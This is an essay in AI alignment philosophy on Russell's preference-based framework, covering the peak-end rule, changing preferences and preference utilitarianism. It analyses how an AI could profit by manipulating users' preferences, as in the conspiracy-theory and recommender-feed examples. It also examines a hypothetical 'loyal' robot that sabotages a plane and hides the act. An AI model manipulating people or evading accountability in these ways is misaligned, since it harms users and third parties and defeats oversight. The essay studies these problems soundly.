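Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish several things that "utility" might mean. Instant utility is how good or bad a moment feels. Remembered utility is how the person later rates the whole episode, and decision utility is the weight an outcome has in the person's choices. Total utility is the sum of instant utility over the episode. If u₁, u₂, …, uₙ are the instant utilities at equal intervals, then:

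total utility = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

The sum follows from their assumptions, one of which is that a moment counts the same whenever it occurs. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) argue for summing with the example of painful daily injections. If nine injections are worse than seven by exactly the pain of two injections, then the badness of the whole course is the sum of the pain of each injection.

The peak-end rule is a prediction about memory. It says that people rate an episode by the average of its most intense moment and its last one:

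remembered utility ≈ ½(u_peak + u_end)

Suppose a patient rates the pain of a four-minute medical procedure, minute by minute, as 3, 6, 8 and 7. The total is 24, and the peak-end average is (8 + 7)/2 = 7.5. Suppose the doctor then leaves the instrument in place for two more minutes, which the patient rates as 4 and 1. The patient has now suffered more, because the total rises to 29, but will remember the procedure as milder, because the peak-end average falls to (8 + 1)/2 = 4.5.

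### Colonoscopies

In *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) studied 154 patients having a colonoscopy and 133 having shock-wave treatment for kidney stones. The colonoscopy patients rated their pain every minute and later rated the total. Their procedures lasted 23 minutes on average and varied widely in length. According to Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, the patients' ratings of total pain had a correlation of 0.67 with the peak-end average but only 0.03 with the length of the procedure.

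That study compared patients who happened to have different experiences. In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal procedure or to one in which the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Nobody told the patients which version they were having. Patients given the gentler ending rated the final minutes at 1.7 out of 10 for pain, compared with 2.5 in the other group. Afterward, they rated the discomfort of the whole procedure at 4.4, compared with 4.9. Fewer of them ranked it as the worst in a list of unpleasant experiences that included a visit to the dentist (8.3 percent, compared with 14 percent).

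The trial is good evidence that a gentler ending improves how people remember a procedure, but it did not directly show that they remember a procedure with more total pain as less painful. The longer procedures took only about a minute more on average, and neither length nor average pain differed significantly between the groups. It is reasonable to infer from the design that the extra time added pain, because removing the instrument at once would have been more comfortable.

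The effect on later behavior is less certain. Over about five years, 53 percent of patients with the gentler ending returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for the patients' medical history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctor had found.

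### Is the peak-end rule right?

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from studies of the peak-end rule. The correlation between peak-end scores and people's later evaluations was 0.58, while the length of an experience had almost no effect. But the average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and the end did. In the randomized colonoscopy trial, too, patients' memories were more closely related to their average pain than to their worst or final pain.

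An average would also explain why people prefer the longer episode. In the invented procedure, the two extra minutes lower the average pain from 6 to about 4.8. The evidence that people neglect duration is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give special weight to peaks and endings. Kahneman's challenge depends only on people neglecting duration, because a sum, unlike an average, depends on how long an experience lasts. *Mental effort and discomfort* found the same pattern in people doing a demanding mental task, where the average, peak and final levels each helped to predict what they remembered but the total did not.

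These findings may not extend to whole lives. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) describes research in which peaks and endings had less influence after several weeks, as people came to rely on general knowledge about the event. It also describes a study in three national samples, in which people rating a whole day largely ignored how it ended. The time-weighted average of their feelings over the day best predicted their ratings.

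### Russell's reply

Russell answers that no law requires people to value an experience by adding up its moments. Suppose Harriet can have either of two sequences of pleasure:

[10, 10, 10, 10, 10] or [0, 0, 40, 0, 0]

The first adds up to 50 and the second to 40, but she might prefer the second because she cares most about the best moment. Similarly, if she has tried both Pepsi and Coke and strongly prefers Pepsi, it would be absurd to make her drink Coke because a hedonimeter had recorded more pleasure from it. In his *Provably Beneficial AI* slides, Russell lists "non-additive, memory-laden preferences" among the complications of real people that machines will have to deal with.

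Kahneman partly agrees. *Back to Bentham?* recommends total utility only where someone has already judged, separately, that experience is what matters. In *Human Compatible*, Russell quotes Kahneman's remark that a theory of well-being cannot ignore what people want. Yet Kahneman saw the cold-water result as a problem for the view that people choose rationally.

Russell adds that memories affect the rest of a person's life. The memory of a wedding day, or of an afternoon spent picking blackberries and making jam, can help someone through years of drudgery. The remembering self may take this effect into account, and is presumably the better judge of what the person will remember.

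This is true, but it is compatible with adding up moments. Each time someone enjoys remembering their wedding, they have another pleasant moment, and a sum over their whole life would include it. It would be a mistake to stop adding when the wedding ends. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) makes the related criticism of total utility that it may be hard to find episodes in a person's life whose value doesn't depend on the other episodes.

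### Choices made from false memories

Russell's reply works for Harriet if she knows what both sequences would be like. But most of the students in the cold-water experiment misremembered which trial had been worse, so they chose based on a false belief, like Russell's traveler who asked for coffee at the gas station.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin give a more extreme example. A man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which shocks him whenever he takes out the toast. He never remembers the shock, so he uses both toasters equally often. His choices show no preference between them, but he gasps and pulls back his hand each time he is shocked. Russell's definition of behavior is broad enough to include the gasp, and a well-designed household robot would throw away the toaster that shocks him.

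The robot should overrule the man's choice of toaster but not Harriet's choice of Pepsi. The man would stop using the faulty toaster if someone told him about the shocks, while Harriet might look at the hedonimeter readings and still want Pepsi. A machine could test whether a person would keep a preference after getting an accurate account of the experience. By that standard, most of the students probably preferred less pain and were wrong about how to get it. Russell can accept this and still hold that the students had preferences, but he must treat memory as another source of error that a machine has to model.

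His two-films test is harder to defend. Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people 16 clips without plots, some pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and some unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each clip had one version of about 45 seconds and another of about two minutes. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin report that the length of a clip had almost no effect on how people rated it afterward. In a second experiment, participants chose clips for a videotape meant to cause future viewers as little unpleasantness as possible. Length did not affect their rankings either.

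Someone who had watched two films of possible future lives would also have to judge them from memory. If people judge such films as they judge short clips, they might give little weight to how long the good and bad periods last. Russell could specify that the viewer remembers everything and pays attention to duration. This is a modest idealization, since people readily agree that duration matters when someone points it out. But the final authority would then be the judgment a person would make with a better memory, not that of any actual person's experiencing or remembering self, and a machine would have to estimate it.

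### Should a machine prolong the procedure?

Suppose a medical robot is carrying out the invented procedure and can either stop after four minutes or add the two milder ones. If it aims to minimize the patient's pain during the procedure, it should stop. If it aims only to give the patient the best memory, it should continue. But the remembering self can't be the only authority on what the patient prefers. By the peak-end rule, a robot with only the second aim would also have no reason to avoid adding another hour of pain at level 1, because neither the worst moment nor the last would change.

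On Russell's account, the robot should compare the patient's whole possible futures. Suppose, for simplicity, that the patient wants as little pain and distress as possible over a lifetime, and that each point of remembered pain causes one unit of distress in later years. The two extra minutes add 5 units of pain now and prevent 7.5 − 4.5 = 3 units of distress later, so on these figures alone the robot should stop.

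The better memory might also make the patient more likely to return for a checkup that could find cancer early. Let V be the value of that visit. The trial found an unadjusted difference of 5 percentage points in return rates. If the gentler ending raises the chance of a return by that much, it is worthwhile when 3 + 0.05V > 5, or when V is more than 40, which is equivalent to avoiding five minutes of pain at level 8.

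The answer would also vary from patient to patient. The gentler ending had almost no effect on the return rate among patients in the trial whom Redelmeier and colleagues classified as likely to return anyway. Among the others, it raised the rate from 32 to 43 percent. With that 11-point increase, V would have to be only a little over 18.

This calculation leaves out whether the patient has agreed. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should prolong pain when their patients will judge the episode less bad as a result. Kahneman and colleagues had already recognized that consent might not settle the question. They assume that few patients would accept extra pain if someone only explained the reason for it, yet their results suggest that patients who had tried both versions would usually choose the longer one. Experience normally makes a choice better informed, but here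 it may also cause the error.

Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule*, objects to doing this secretly, because patients cannot refuse something they do not know about. Telling them might weaken the effect, and the randomized trial did not test whether it would. (Armitage also says that patients with the gentler ending were significantly more likely to return, without mentioning that this was true only after adjustment.)

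A robot built on Russell's principles could show the patient both pain profiles, explain the likely effect on memory and ask which one they want. If the patient understands this and chooses the longer procedure, their preference does not depend on a false memory, and the robot has no reason to overrule it. It should also look for options that are better by both standards. Armitage mentions using painkillers to reduce the worst pain, which would lower both the total and the peak.

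### What additive rewards leave out

A patient who chooses the longer procedure because of how its pain changes over time may have a preference that the usual sum of rewards cannot represent. Russell explains that researchers adopted the sum for mathematical convenience and only later found assumptions that would justify it. He cites the economist Tjalling Koopmans, whose central condition is roughly that what happens at one time does not affect how a person ranks what could happen at other times.

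Russell's example is consistent with that condition. If the reward for each moment is the square of the pleasure, Harriet's steady sequence is worth 5 × 10² = 500 and her single good moment is worth 40² = 1,600. An additive model can therefore represent her choice, as long as the reward is not just the amount of pleasure.

But suppose she cares only about the best moment. She is then indifferent between [40, 0] and [40, 30], because the best moment is 40 in both. An additive model can value these sequences equally only if it assigns the same reward to a pleasure of 30 as to a pleasure of 0 at the second moment. Yet she prefers [0, 30] to [0, 0], so the model must also assign a higher reward to the 30. No choice of rewards satisfies both conditions, even if the reward for a given pleasure can differ from one moment to the next. A sum of separate rewards can't represent her preferences because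 the value of the second moment depends on what came before.

As with the promise to pay a friend $20, designers can get around this by having the machine record the relevant part of the past. If the machine tracks the highest pleasure so far and gives a reward only for improvements on it, [40, 30] earns 40 + 0 and [0, 30] earns 0 + 30, so without discounting the sum equals the best moment. For a preference based on the peak and the end, the machine only has to identify the last moment as well. Other preferences may depend on whether a life improved, how varied it was or whether its hardships led to anything. Before the machine can learn any of these, designers have to give it a suitable record of the past or a way of learning what to record.

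## What should a machine do when a person's preferences change?

Alice has health problems, and she asks her AI assistant to refuse any request she later makes for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to show a gap in theories that assume fixed preferences. In an assistance game, θ, which represents the person's preferences, never changes, so the theory does not determine whether the assistant should follow Alice's earlier or later instruction.

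In a more sinister version of the example, an assistant trained to maximize Alice's later satisfaction might find it easier to soothe her worries about her health than to keep encouraging her to eat well. She would end up content in a way that would have horrified her at the start. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell, a co-author of that paper, distinguishes the philosophical problem of how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change from the practical problem of making sure that machines have no incentive to change them.

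Neither problem arises when people merely find out what they like. Someone who tries durian and enjoys it has learned about a preference. *Human Compatible* calls this preference update. Preference change gives people new preferences without evidence about their old ones, and drugs and brain surgery are the extreme cases. Russell sees no obvious rational basis for it. If Harriet prefers A to B, it is hard to see why she would agree to an experience that will make her prefer and choose B.

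### Which self should the machine obey?

Under Russell's principles, machines should serve the current preferences of people now alive. He is thinking of societies like ancient Rome, whose citizens enjoyed watching gladiators die, and he expects later generations to find some of our own attitudes repulsive, perhaps those toward animals. Machines should therefore follow preferences as they change.

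This works less well within a single life, because many of the decisions people make now affect them later. People often change their preferences about end-of-life care dramatically once they are seriously ill. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release, but a machine that always followed the current request would have untied him.

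In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) retells a harder case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young Russian count, a socialist, signs a document that will give his estates to the peasants when he inherits them. Only his wife can cancel it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later asks. Years later, he has become conservative and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse. Yet nobody has bewitched the older count, and his new values are likely to last. Alice's assistant is in much the same position as the count's wife.

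Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of selves at different times, each with its own utility function. The person should choose by a weighted average of those functions:

U(o) = α₁U₁(o) + α₂U₂(o) + … + αₙUₙ(o)

Here Uᵢ(o) is how much the self at time i values outcome o, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. Values need averaging because a later self could fairly complain if an earlier self ignored what the later one will value. Beliefs don't, since all the selves aim to get the facts right and the person's current beliefs are the best attempt so far.

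Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who must choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She values independence slightly less than conformity, but she doesn't want as much conformity as police work demands. She also knows that people tend to adopt the values of their workplace. Suppose her past and present selves value the police job at 2 and the conservation job at 6. If she goes into conservation, her values will stay the same and her future self will also value that job at 6. If she joins the police, her future self will value the police job at 18.

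Let w be the weight of the future self. Conservation is worth 6 whatever w is, and the police job is worth 2(1 − w) + 18w = 2 + 16w. The police job is better if w is more than ¼. If the three selves have equal weights, the police job scores about 7.3 and Aneri should join. If the future self has a weight of 0.2, the job scores 5.2 and she should not.

The answer depends just as much on the scale. The future officer's 18 can be compared with the present Aneri's 6 only if both are in the same units. If that future satisfaction were worth 9 in today's units, w would have to be more than 4/7 for the police job to score higher. Comparing two selves in this way is in principle no easier than comparing two people.

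Equal weights can also favor giving up one's values. The same numbers could apply to a choice between working to make an oppressive society slightly better and learning to love it as it is. Pettigrew calls such a conclusion "monstrous" in some cases. (People who have learned to want little because they never had much pose a further difficulty, since their preferences may already be adapted in this way.) He therefore suggests giving less weight to selves whose relevant values are further from one's present values. He expects a future self's weight to shrink as its values become more extreme, which would cancel out the effect of its larger numbers.

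The outcome depends on how fast the weight, w, shrinks as the future officer's rating, k, rises. Aneri joins the police if w × (k − 2) is more than 4. If w falls in proportion to 1/(k − 2), the product stays constant, so greater future enthusiasm can't change her decision. If w falls only in proportion to 1/√(k − 2), the product keeps growing with k, so she joins if her future self is enthusiastic enough.

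Russell could answer more simply that, on his broad definition of a preference, Aneri's present ranking of complete futures already includes her concern for the officer she might become. Pettigrew accepts that separate weights would be unnecessary if preferences were basic and utilities only represented them, but he rejects that view because it does not match how people deliberate. Even if Russell is right, the machine would know only what Aneri wants now, and she may rank the same futures differently next year.

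### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that this kind of calculation fails for some choices. In her best-known example, becoming a parent, people cannot know what it will be like for them until they do it, so they have no basis for giving it a utility. It may also change what they value. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) describes someone who values close friends and volunteer work and would currently rather not adopt a child, but knows that after adopting, they would prefer to spend that time with the child.

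Some economists would say that the person's fundamental preferences have not changed. Someone who likes rollercoasters at 20 and steam trains at 90 may have wanted physical pleasure all along, and only their body has changed. Pettigrew doubts that this explanation works for adoption, because it is not clear what single thing the person wants both before and after adopting.

A machine with records of thousands of new parents might help with the ignorance by predicting better than Harriet how satisfied she would be. Paul would object that someone who bases such a choice on statistics about other people is no longer choosing by their own values. The prediction also wouldn't settle whether the machine should count the satisfaction of a person who does not yet exist against the wishes of one who does.

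Russell's two films have the same problem. If a film of parenthood is vivid enough to show Harriet what it is like, it may also make her love the child, and her verdict would then come from someone the film had changed. If the film doesn't change her values, it has left out a large part of the experience.

Asking people afterward whether they approve is no better. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge, an attempt to steer a choice without removing options, is acceptable if the people nudged would approve of it. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get a reluctant citizen to adopt. The citizen comes to love the child and, on learning what the government did, is glad. By the same test, a machine could justify almost any manipulation that left people grateful for it.

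### Why changing people can pay

Suppose a machine earns a points per day by serving a person's existing preferences. By paying a one-off cost c, it could give the person preferences that earn it b points per day. Over H days it earns aH if it leaves the person alone and bH − c if it does not. If b is greater than a, changing the person pays whenever

H > c/(b − a)

If a machine's objective counts satisfaction after a person's preferences change, the machine has an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy. The longer it plans ahead, the greater the loss it will accept to do so. Uncertainty about preferences does not remove the incentive, since a machine can be unsure what someone wants today and still predict which wants would be easy to satisfy tomorrow.

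Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown them at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops, he returns to his natural state. Over two steps, constant exposure scores −100 + 100 = 0 and leaving him alone scores 20, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps, constant exposure scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30, so the system shows him conspiracy theories.

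They also prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible switch between them. If the machine can earn a higher long-run average reward after the switch than it could before, then over a long enough period every optimal policy makes the switch.

Shortening the machine's planning period would not solve this. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead is the most likely to recommend it. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid clickbait.

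### Have social media feeds done this already?

Russell's main example is the software that picks posts for social media feeds. In *Human Compatible*, he writes that its designers typically tell it to maximize the chance that users click. He argues that it does this better by making people's preferences more predictable than by simply showing them what they like, and that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* says only that the effect may be contributing to polarization and extremism in many countries.

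His claim requires that feeds change what people want, that the change is toward extremes, and that the software has learned to cause it because it earns clicks. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a 2021 forum post, accepts that a sophisticated enough system would do this but doubts that existing ones did. It argues that making someone more predictable is hard, and that the gain might be tiny compared with the gain from guessing better what they already like. Introducing a user to a new channel may also lead to many more clicks, but the introduction gives the user information and need not change what they want. One reply pointed out that Facebook had tested a method that plans ahead when sending notifications, which would at least create an incentive to change users' preferences.

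Experiments on feeds address only part of the claim. In a 2023 study in *Science*, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no significant change in their political polarization. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported in the same journal that increasing or reducing the hostile partisan content people saw on X for about ten days shifted their feelings toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. A feed's content can therefore affect political feelings, at least slightly and for a short time.

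Neither result settles whether years of algorithmic feeds have made societies more extreme. Guess's participants had already used the ordinary feed, and most people around them still did. The experiments also did not test whether any algorithm had learned to alter its users. Hostile posts may simply attract clicks and polarize users as a side effect. Russell's mechanism is sound in theory, but the evidence does not support his confident claims about its consequences.

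Designers can act before the historical question is settled. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that designers estimate how a system would shift its users' preferences before releasing it. Designers would then judge whether the shifts are undesirable, which is the hard part, and perhaps train the system to avoid them.

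### Eight rules for changing preferences

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues asks what a machine should aim for if its designers know exactly how a person's preferences can change. Their model is called a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It adds to the usual states and actions a set Θ of the person's possible "cognitive states", each with its own reward function. The machine's action affects both the next state of the world and the next θ. Since each θ may rate the same action differently, the designers have to choose which ratings count. The paper compares eight options:

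| Rule | Whose ratings count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step | The machine gains by making people easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Manipulation can pay even over a single step |
| Initial | The person at the start | The machine may lock in early preferences or make the person miserable |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the machine | The machine cannot help them improve on that course, and may still influence them badly |
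| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, but the machine must not alter how their preferences develop | Often the machine can do little or nothing |
| Myopic | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Clickbait still pays, and the machine cannot plan |
| Privileged | One set of preferences that designers consider correct | Designers must make the moral choice themselves |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set of preferences the person could come to have, each of which must rate the machine at least as good as no machine | Often the machine can only do nothing |

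The initial rule can have bad results, even though a machine that counts only a person's original preferences seems to have no reason to change them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the machine learns his preferences, it will keep him one. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A machine that follows his original preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though by then he rates every step at −10.

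Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. Their tiny examples show that each rule can fail but don't show how often it would, and other rules are possible. But they also give a reason to doubt that any general formula will work. In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energized, she rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's numbers in the conspiracy theory example are identical, so a formula that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike, though many people would want the machine to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

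An obvious reply is that Bob now has false beliefs. In this model a cognitive state includes beliefs as well as preferences, so a machine could estimate how Bob would rate the videos if he knew the truth. Carroll and colleagues discuss this option but think beliefs and preferences would be very hard to separate in practice. Checking a few facts may be enough for Bob, but it would not resolve the case of Derek, or of the person deciding whether to adopt, whose later selves need not be mistaken about anything.

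Later work has widened the problem more than solved it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that shifts in people's moral judgments undermine the usual training methods, and that researchers need to track preferences over time to find out whether and how they change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and describe preferences as partly formed by the interactions meant to reveal them. For example, people favor a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than its death rate, although the two figures give the same information. A machine may therefore help to form people's preferences by asking about them.

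Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how preferences develop, so that any change is coherent, rests on good evidence, involves no manipulation, and is one the person would endorse on reflection. These conditions are sensible, but they sometimes conflict, and somebody has to decide what counts as manipulation. The endorsement also has to come from the person as they are at some particular time.

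### Do preferences about preferences end the regress?

Russell rejects a ban on changing people's preferences because it would be impossible to follow, since any useful robot will change its owner's experiences and so, probably, their preferences. In *Human Compatible*, he suggests instead that machines learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about which processes of change are acceptable. He refers to processes because wanting a specific change often means already having the new preference, as when someone wishes cake tempted them less. Pettigrew's example of Giang fits this explanation less well. Giang values seriousness, thinks joking is a waste of time and doesn't want to give up that view, but would like to care slightly more about frivolity. Spending time with a wittier friend would probably have that effect.

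Russell favors processes such as traveling, joining a community that debates many moral traditions, or spending time alone to think. He calls them "preference-neutral" because the person does not expect their preferences to move in any particular direction as a result. He compares them to an experiment, which people expect to benefit from even though nobody knows the result in advance.

Whether a process is neutral depends on who predicts its effects. Harriet may not know how a year abroad will change her, while a machine that has studied thousands of travelers may be able to predict it well. The machine could then choose among processes that are all neutral from her point of view and steer her in any direction. To prevent this, the definition of neutrality would also have to cover the machine's predictions. But then almost nothing would be neutral for a machine that can predict the effects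 of everything. Parenthood isn't neutral even from Harriet's point of view, since she can expect to care more about her child, and few people would want a machine to discourage it for that reason.

Neutrality is also not enough. Russell notes that hitting yourself on the head may change your preferences unpredictably, but few people expect it to improve them. A machine therefore needs to know which neutral processes a person accepts, and that preference can change too. Pettigrew makes this objection to higher-order preferences in general. The person who adopts a child will probably come to prefer being someone who puts children first, so the machine has to choose between their old and new meta-preferences, just as it did with their preferences. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, another forum post, suggests that an AI might eventually settle the matter by formalizing people's preferences at every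 level, but adding levels does not help if they all change together.

The regress stops when the different selves agree about the process. Ulysses wants to be tied up before he hears the Sirens and is glad of it afterward, and he objects only while under their spell. Someone who did not want children, but was tricked into having them and now adores them, may still agree with their earlier self that the trick was wrong. A machine could rely on agreement of this kind without deciding which self's life goes better. It could not do so with a Bob who now approves of how he was converted, or with the Russian count, who rejects the arrangement his younger self made. The eight rules cannot be used to test how many cases agreement would settle, because the model gives people no way to rate a change in their preferences directly, which Carroll and colleagues list among its limitations.

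Russell is wary of going beyond what people would accept. He criticizes nudges for assuming a particular idea of a better life, and would prefer tools that show people the long-term consequences of their decisions. He is tempted by using machines to make people more altruistic and less cruel or envious, but says that anyone who tries should proceed with "extreme caution". He also expects regulators to prohibit designs that consistently manipulate preferences. Because such a ban would limit how a machine may satisfy preferences, it would protect Bob even if he later came to approve of what the machine did to him. Regulators would have to decide which methods to forbid without waiting for Bob's earlier and later selves to agree.

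## Is maximizing the realization of human preferences preference utilitarianism?

When a machine's actions affect several people, it has to weigh their preferences against one another, and Russell turns to utilitarianism for a way to do this. In *Human Compatible*, he calls John Harsanyi's preference utilitarianism "roughly consistent" with his own first principle, that a machine's only objective is to realize human preferences. But he denies wanting to give machines ethics.

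Russell's first principle alone is not preference utilitarianism. It comes very close when he adds that machines should sum everyone's utilities with equal weight. He then has to depart from equal weight, because he thinks nobody would buy a machine that applied it.

### Harsanyi, Hare and Singer

Utilitarians have long disagreed about what to maximize. Jeremy Bentham chose happiness, John Stuart Mill ranked intellectual pleasures above those of sensation, and G. E. Moore valued states of mind such as the contemplation of beauty. Russell thinks philosophers need not settle this, because people can decide for themselves what is good for them. This is Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy, from a 1977 paper.

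Harsanyi judged what is good for people by their true preferences rather than their manifest ones. True preferences are those they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. He also excluded malicious preferences. Russell notes that Harsanyi offered the theory as a guide to public decisions and did not expect individuals to be so selfless.

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare reached a similar view in *Moral Thinking* (1981) by analyzing the word "ought". Anyone who says that a person ought to do something must accept the same judgment in every similar case, including cases where they would be the person affected. Suppose a driver wants to park where someone has left a bicycle, and the cyclist would mildly prefer that nobody moved it. Hare argued that a driver who fully imagines being the cyclist will acquire an equally strong preference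 about what should happen to them in that position. The driver can then weigh the two preferences as if both were their own, and may move the bicycle if the wish to park is stronger. Hare thought people should usually follow simple rules, and use this kind of reasoning to choose the rules and to resolve conflicts between them.

Peter Singer, who had studied with Hare, applied preference utilitarianism to animals and to killing in *Practical Ethics* (1979). But in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defended hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. They drew on Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Monday, although he knows the agony will hurt just as much on a Tuesday. If his preferences alone determine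 what is good for him, the agony is better for him. Russell could answer that when Tuesday comes, the man will want the pain to stop, but a machine that acted on this would override what he prefers now. Singer came to think that reason can condemn such a preference, so he abandoned preferences for experience. Russell had already made the opposite change, replacing the "quality of human experience" with preferences.

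### Consequentialism, welfarism and sum-ranking

In the introduction to *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (1982), a collection that reprinted Harsanyi's paper, Amartya Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams divided utilitarianism into three claims:

- **Consequentialism:** people should choose actions by how good the resulting states of affairs are.
- **Welfarism:** how good a state of affairs is depends only on the welfare of the individuals in it.
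- **Sum-ranking:** the better state of affairs is the one with the larger total of individual welfare.

Preference utilitarianism accepts all three and measures welfare by how well people's preferences are satisfied.

Suppose Robbie serves a world that contains only Harriet. He is a consequentialist because he chooses the action whose outcome she prefers, but he is a flexible one because her preferences can cover how a result is achieved. If she would rather lose a sale than win it with a lie, Robbie will tell the truth. He is a welfarist only if satisfying Harriet's preferences is the same as making her better off, and the two can differ, as when a doctor volunteers in an epidemic at her own expense. Robbie also has no need to add up preferences across people, since Harriet is the only person. His standard is much like a conscientious butler's, and following it doesn't make either of them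 a utilitarian.

With more than one person, maximizing requires combining their preferences into a single quantity, and the first principle does not specify how. Suppose Robbie can carry out either plan X, which gives Alice a utility of 16 and Bob 0, or plan Y, which gives Alice 9 and Bob 4.

| Rule | Plan X | Plan Y | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the utilities | 16 + 0 = 16 | 9 + 4 = 13 | X |
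| Add their square roots | 4 + 0 = 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 | Y |
| Look only at the worse-off person | 0 | 4 | Y |

Russell suggests giving equal weight to everyone's preferences, and treats this as equivalent to maximizing the sum of utilities. But all three rules treat Alice and Bob alike, since swapping their places would not change the result under any of them. Equal treatment is therefore not enough to justify adding utilities, and Russell relies on Harsanyi's aggregation theorem to complete the justification.

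Even so, Russell does choose to sum preferences. In Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, an article for a general audience, he calls utilitarianism a "plausible answer" to the problem of serving many people. His slides for a talk at a 2019 Future of Life Institute event list "welfare aggregation" as part of the same problem, which suggests that he treats preferences as a measure of welfare. He still differs greatly from Singer, because his first principle counts only human preferences. In *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, he told the physicist Sean Carroll that nothing about intelligence itself would make a machine serve humans instead of Antarctic krill, so designers have to build that in. Designers therefore make a moral choice before the machine learns anybody's preferences.

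Some critics think AI methods are inherently utilitarian. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that a reinforcement learning system reasons like a hedonistic act utilitarian, judging each act by the pleasure it produces. But designers can tie the system's reward to something other than pleasure, such as points in a video game, and a system that maximizes its own reward isn't adding up anyone's welfare. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, concludes more modestly from the same similarity that designers will probably find it easier to give such systems a moral theory based on maximizing something than one based on rights.

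### Ethics for machines or for people?

Russell denies that he is proposing a moral theory, mainly on the grounds that his principles are advice for designers. Philosophers usually state utilitarianism as a theory of what each person ought to do. Someone could reject the theory as a guide to their own life and still want robots to follow it. In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), Robert Goodin similarly argued that utilitarianism suits public officials better than private individuals.

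A standard objection to utilitarianism is that it asks too much. It seems to require people to give away their money until they are nearly as poor as those they help. Williams objected that it also requires them to abandon the projects that give their lives meaning whenever doing so would increase total utility. The robot Robbie has no such projects, and Russell writes that, unlike machines, humans have individual rights that may conflict with any duty to act on behalf of others. He adds that people will certainly require robots to sacrifice themselves to save human lives.

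This answers the objection about demands on the agent. But rights also protect people from what an agent might do to them, and a patient has the same right to keep their organs whether the surgeon is a human or a robot. Russell's project is also closer to moral philosophy than his denial suggests. He calls work on utilitarianism directly relevant because it seeks a formula for making moral decisions on behalf of many people, which is the task he gives to machines.

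### The delayed plane

A simple way for a machine to deal with many people's preferences is to consider only one person's. Russell calls such a machine loyal AI. In his example, Harriet has forgotten her twentieth-anniversary dinner at seven and has to meet the secretary-general at seven thirty. Her robot, Robbie, tells her not to worry, because he has delayed the secretary-general's plane with "some kind of computer malfunction".

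If Harriet cares about other people, a loyal Robbie won't do this, because he knows she would disapprove. The danger comes from owners who don't care. Lawmakers could make owners liable for whatever their robots do, as they often do with dogs, but Russell thinks Robbie would respond by delaying planes without getting caught. Robbie could also do a lot of harm legally, such as cutting in line at the supermarket or walking past someone having a heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream doesn't melt. Russell concludes that a loyal machine has to give some weight to other people's preferences too.

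In *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that Russell seems to imagine a world where only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone had one, he argues, the other robots would watch for cheating and act together to discourage it. Hanson expects no more trouble from clever robot servants than from clever human ones.

Human servants, however, often have scruples of their own. Russell points out that people avoid exploiting many loopholes partly because they understand the moral principles behind the law, and a completely loyal robot would have no reason to care about those principles. Robots that police one another on behalf of their owners would also do little for people who cannot afford a robot.

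### The Somalia problem

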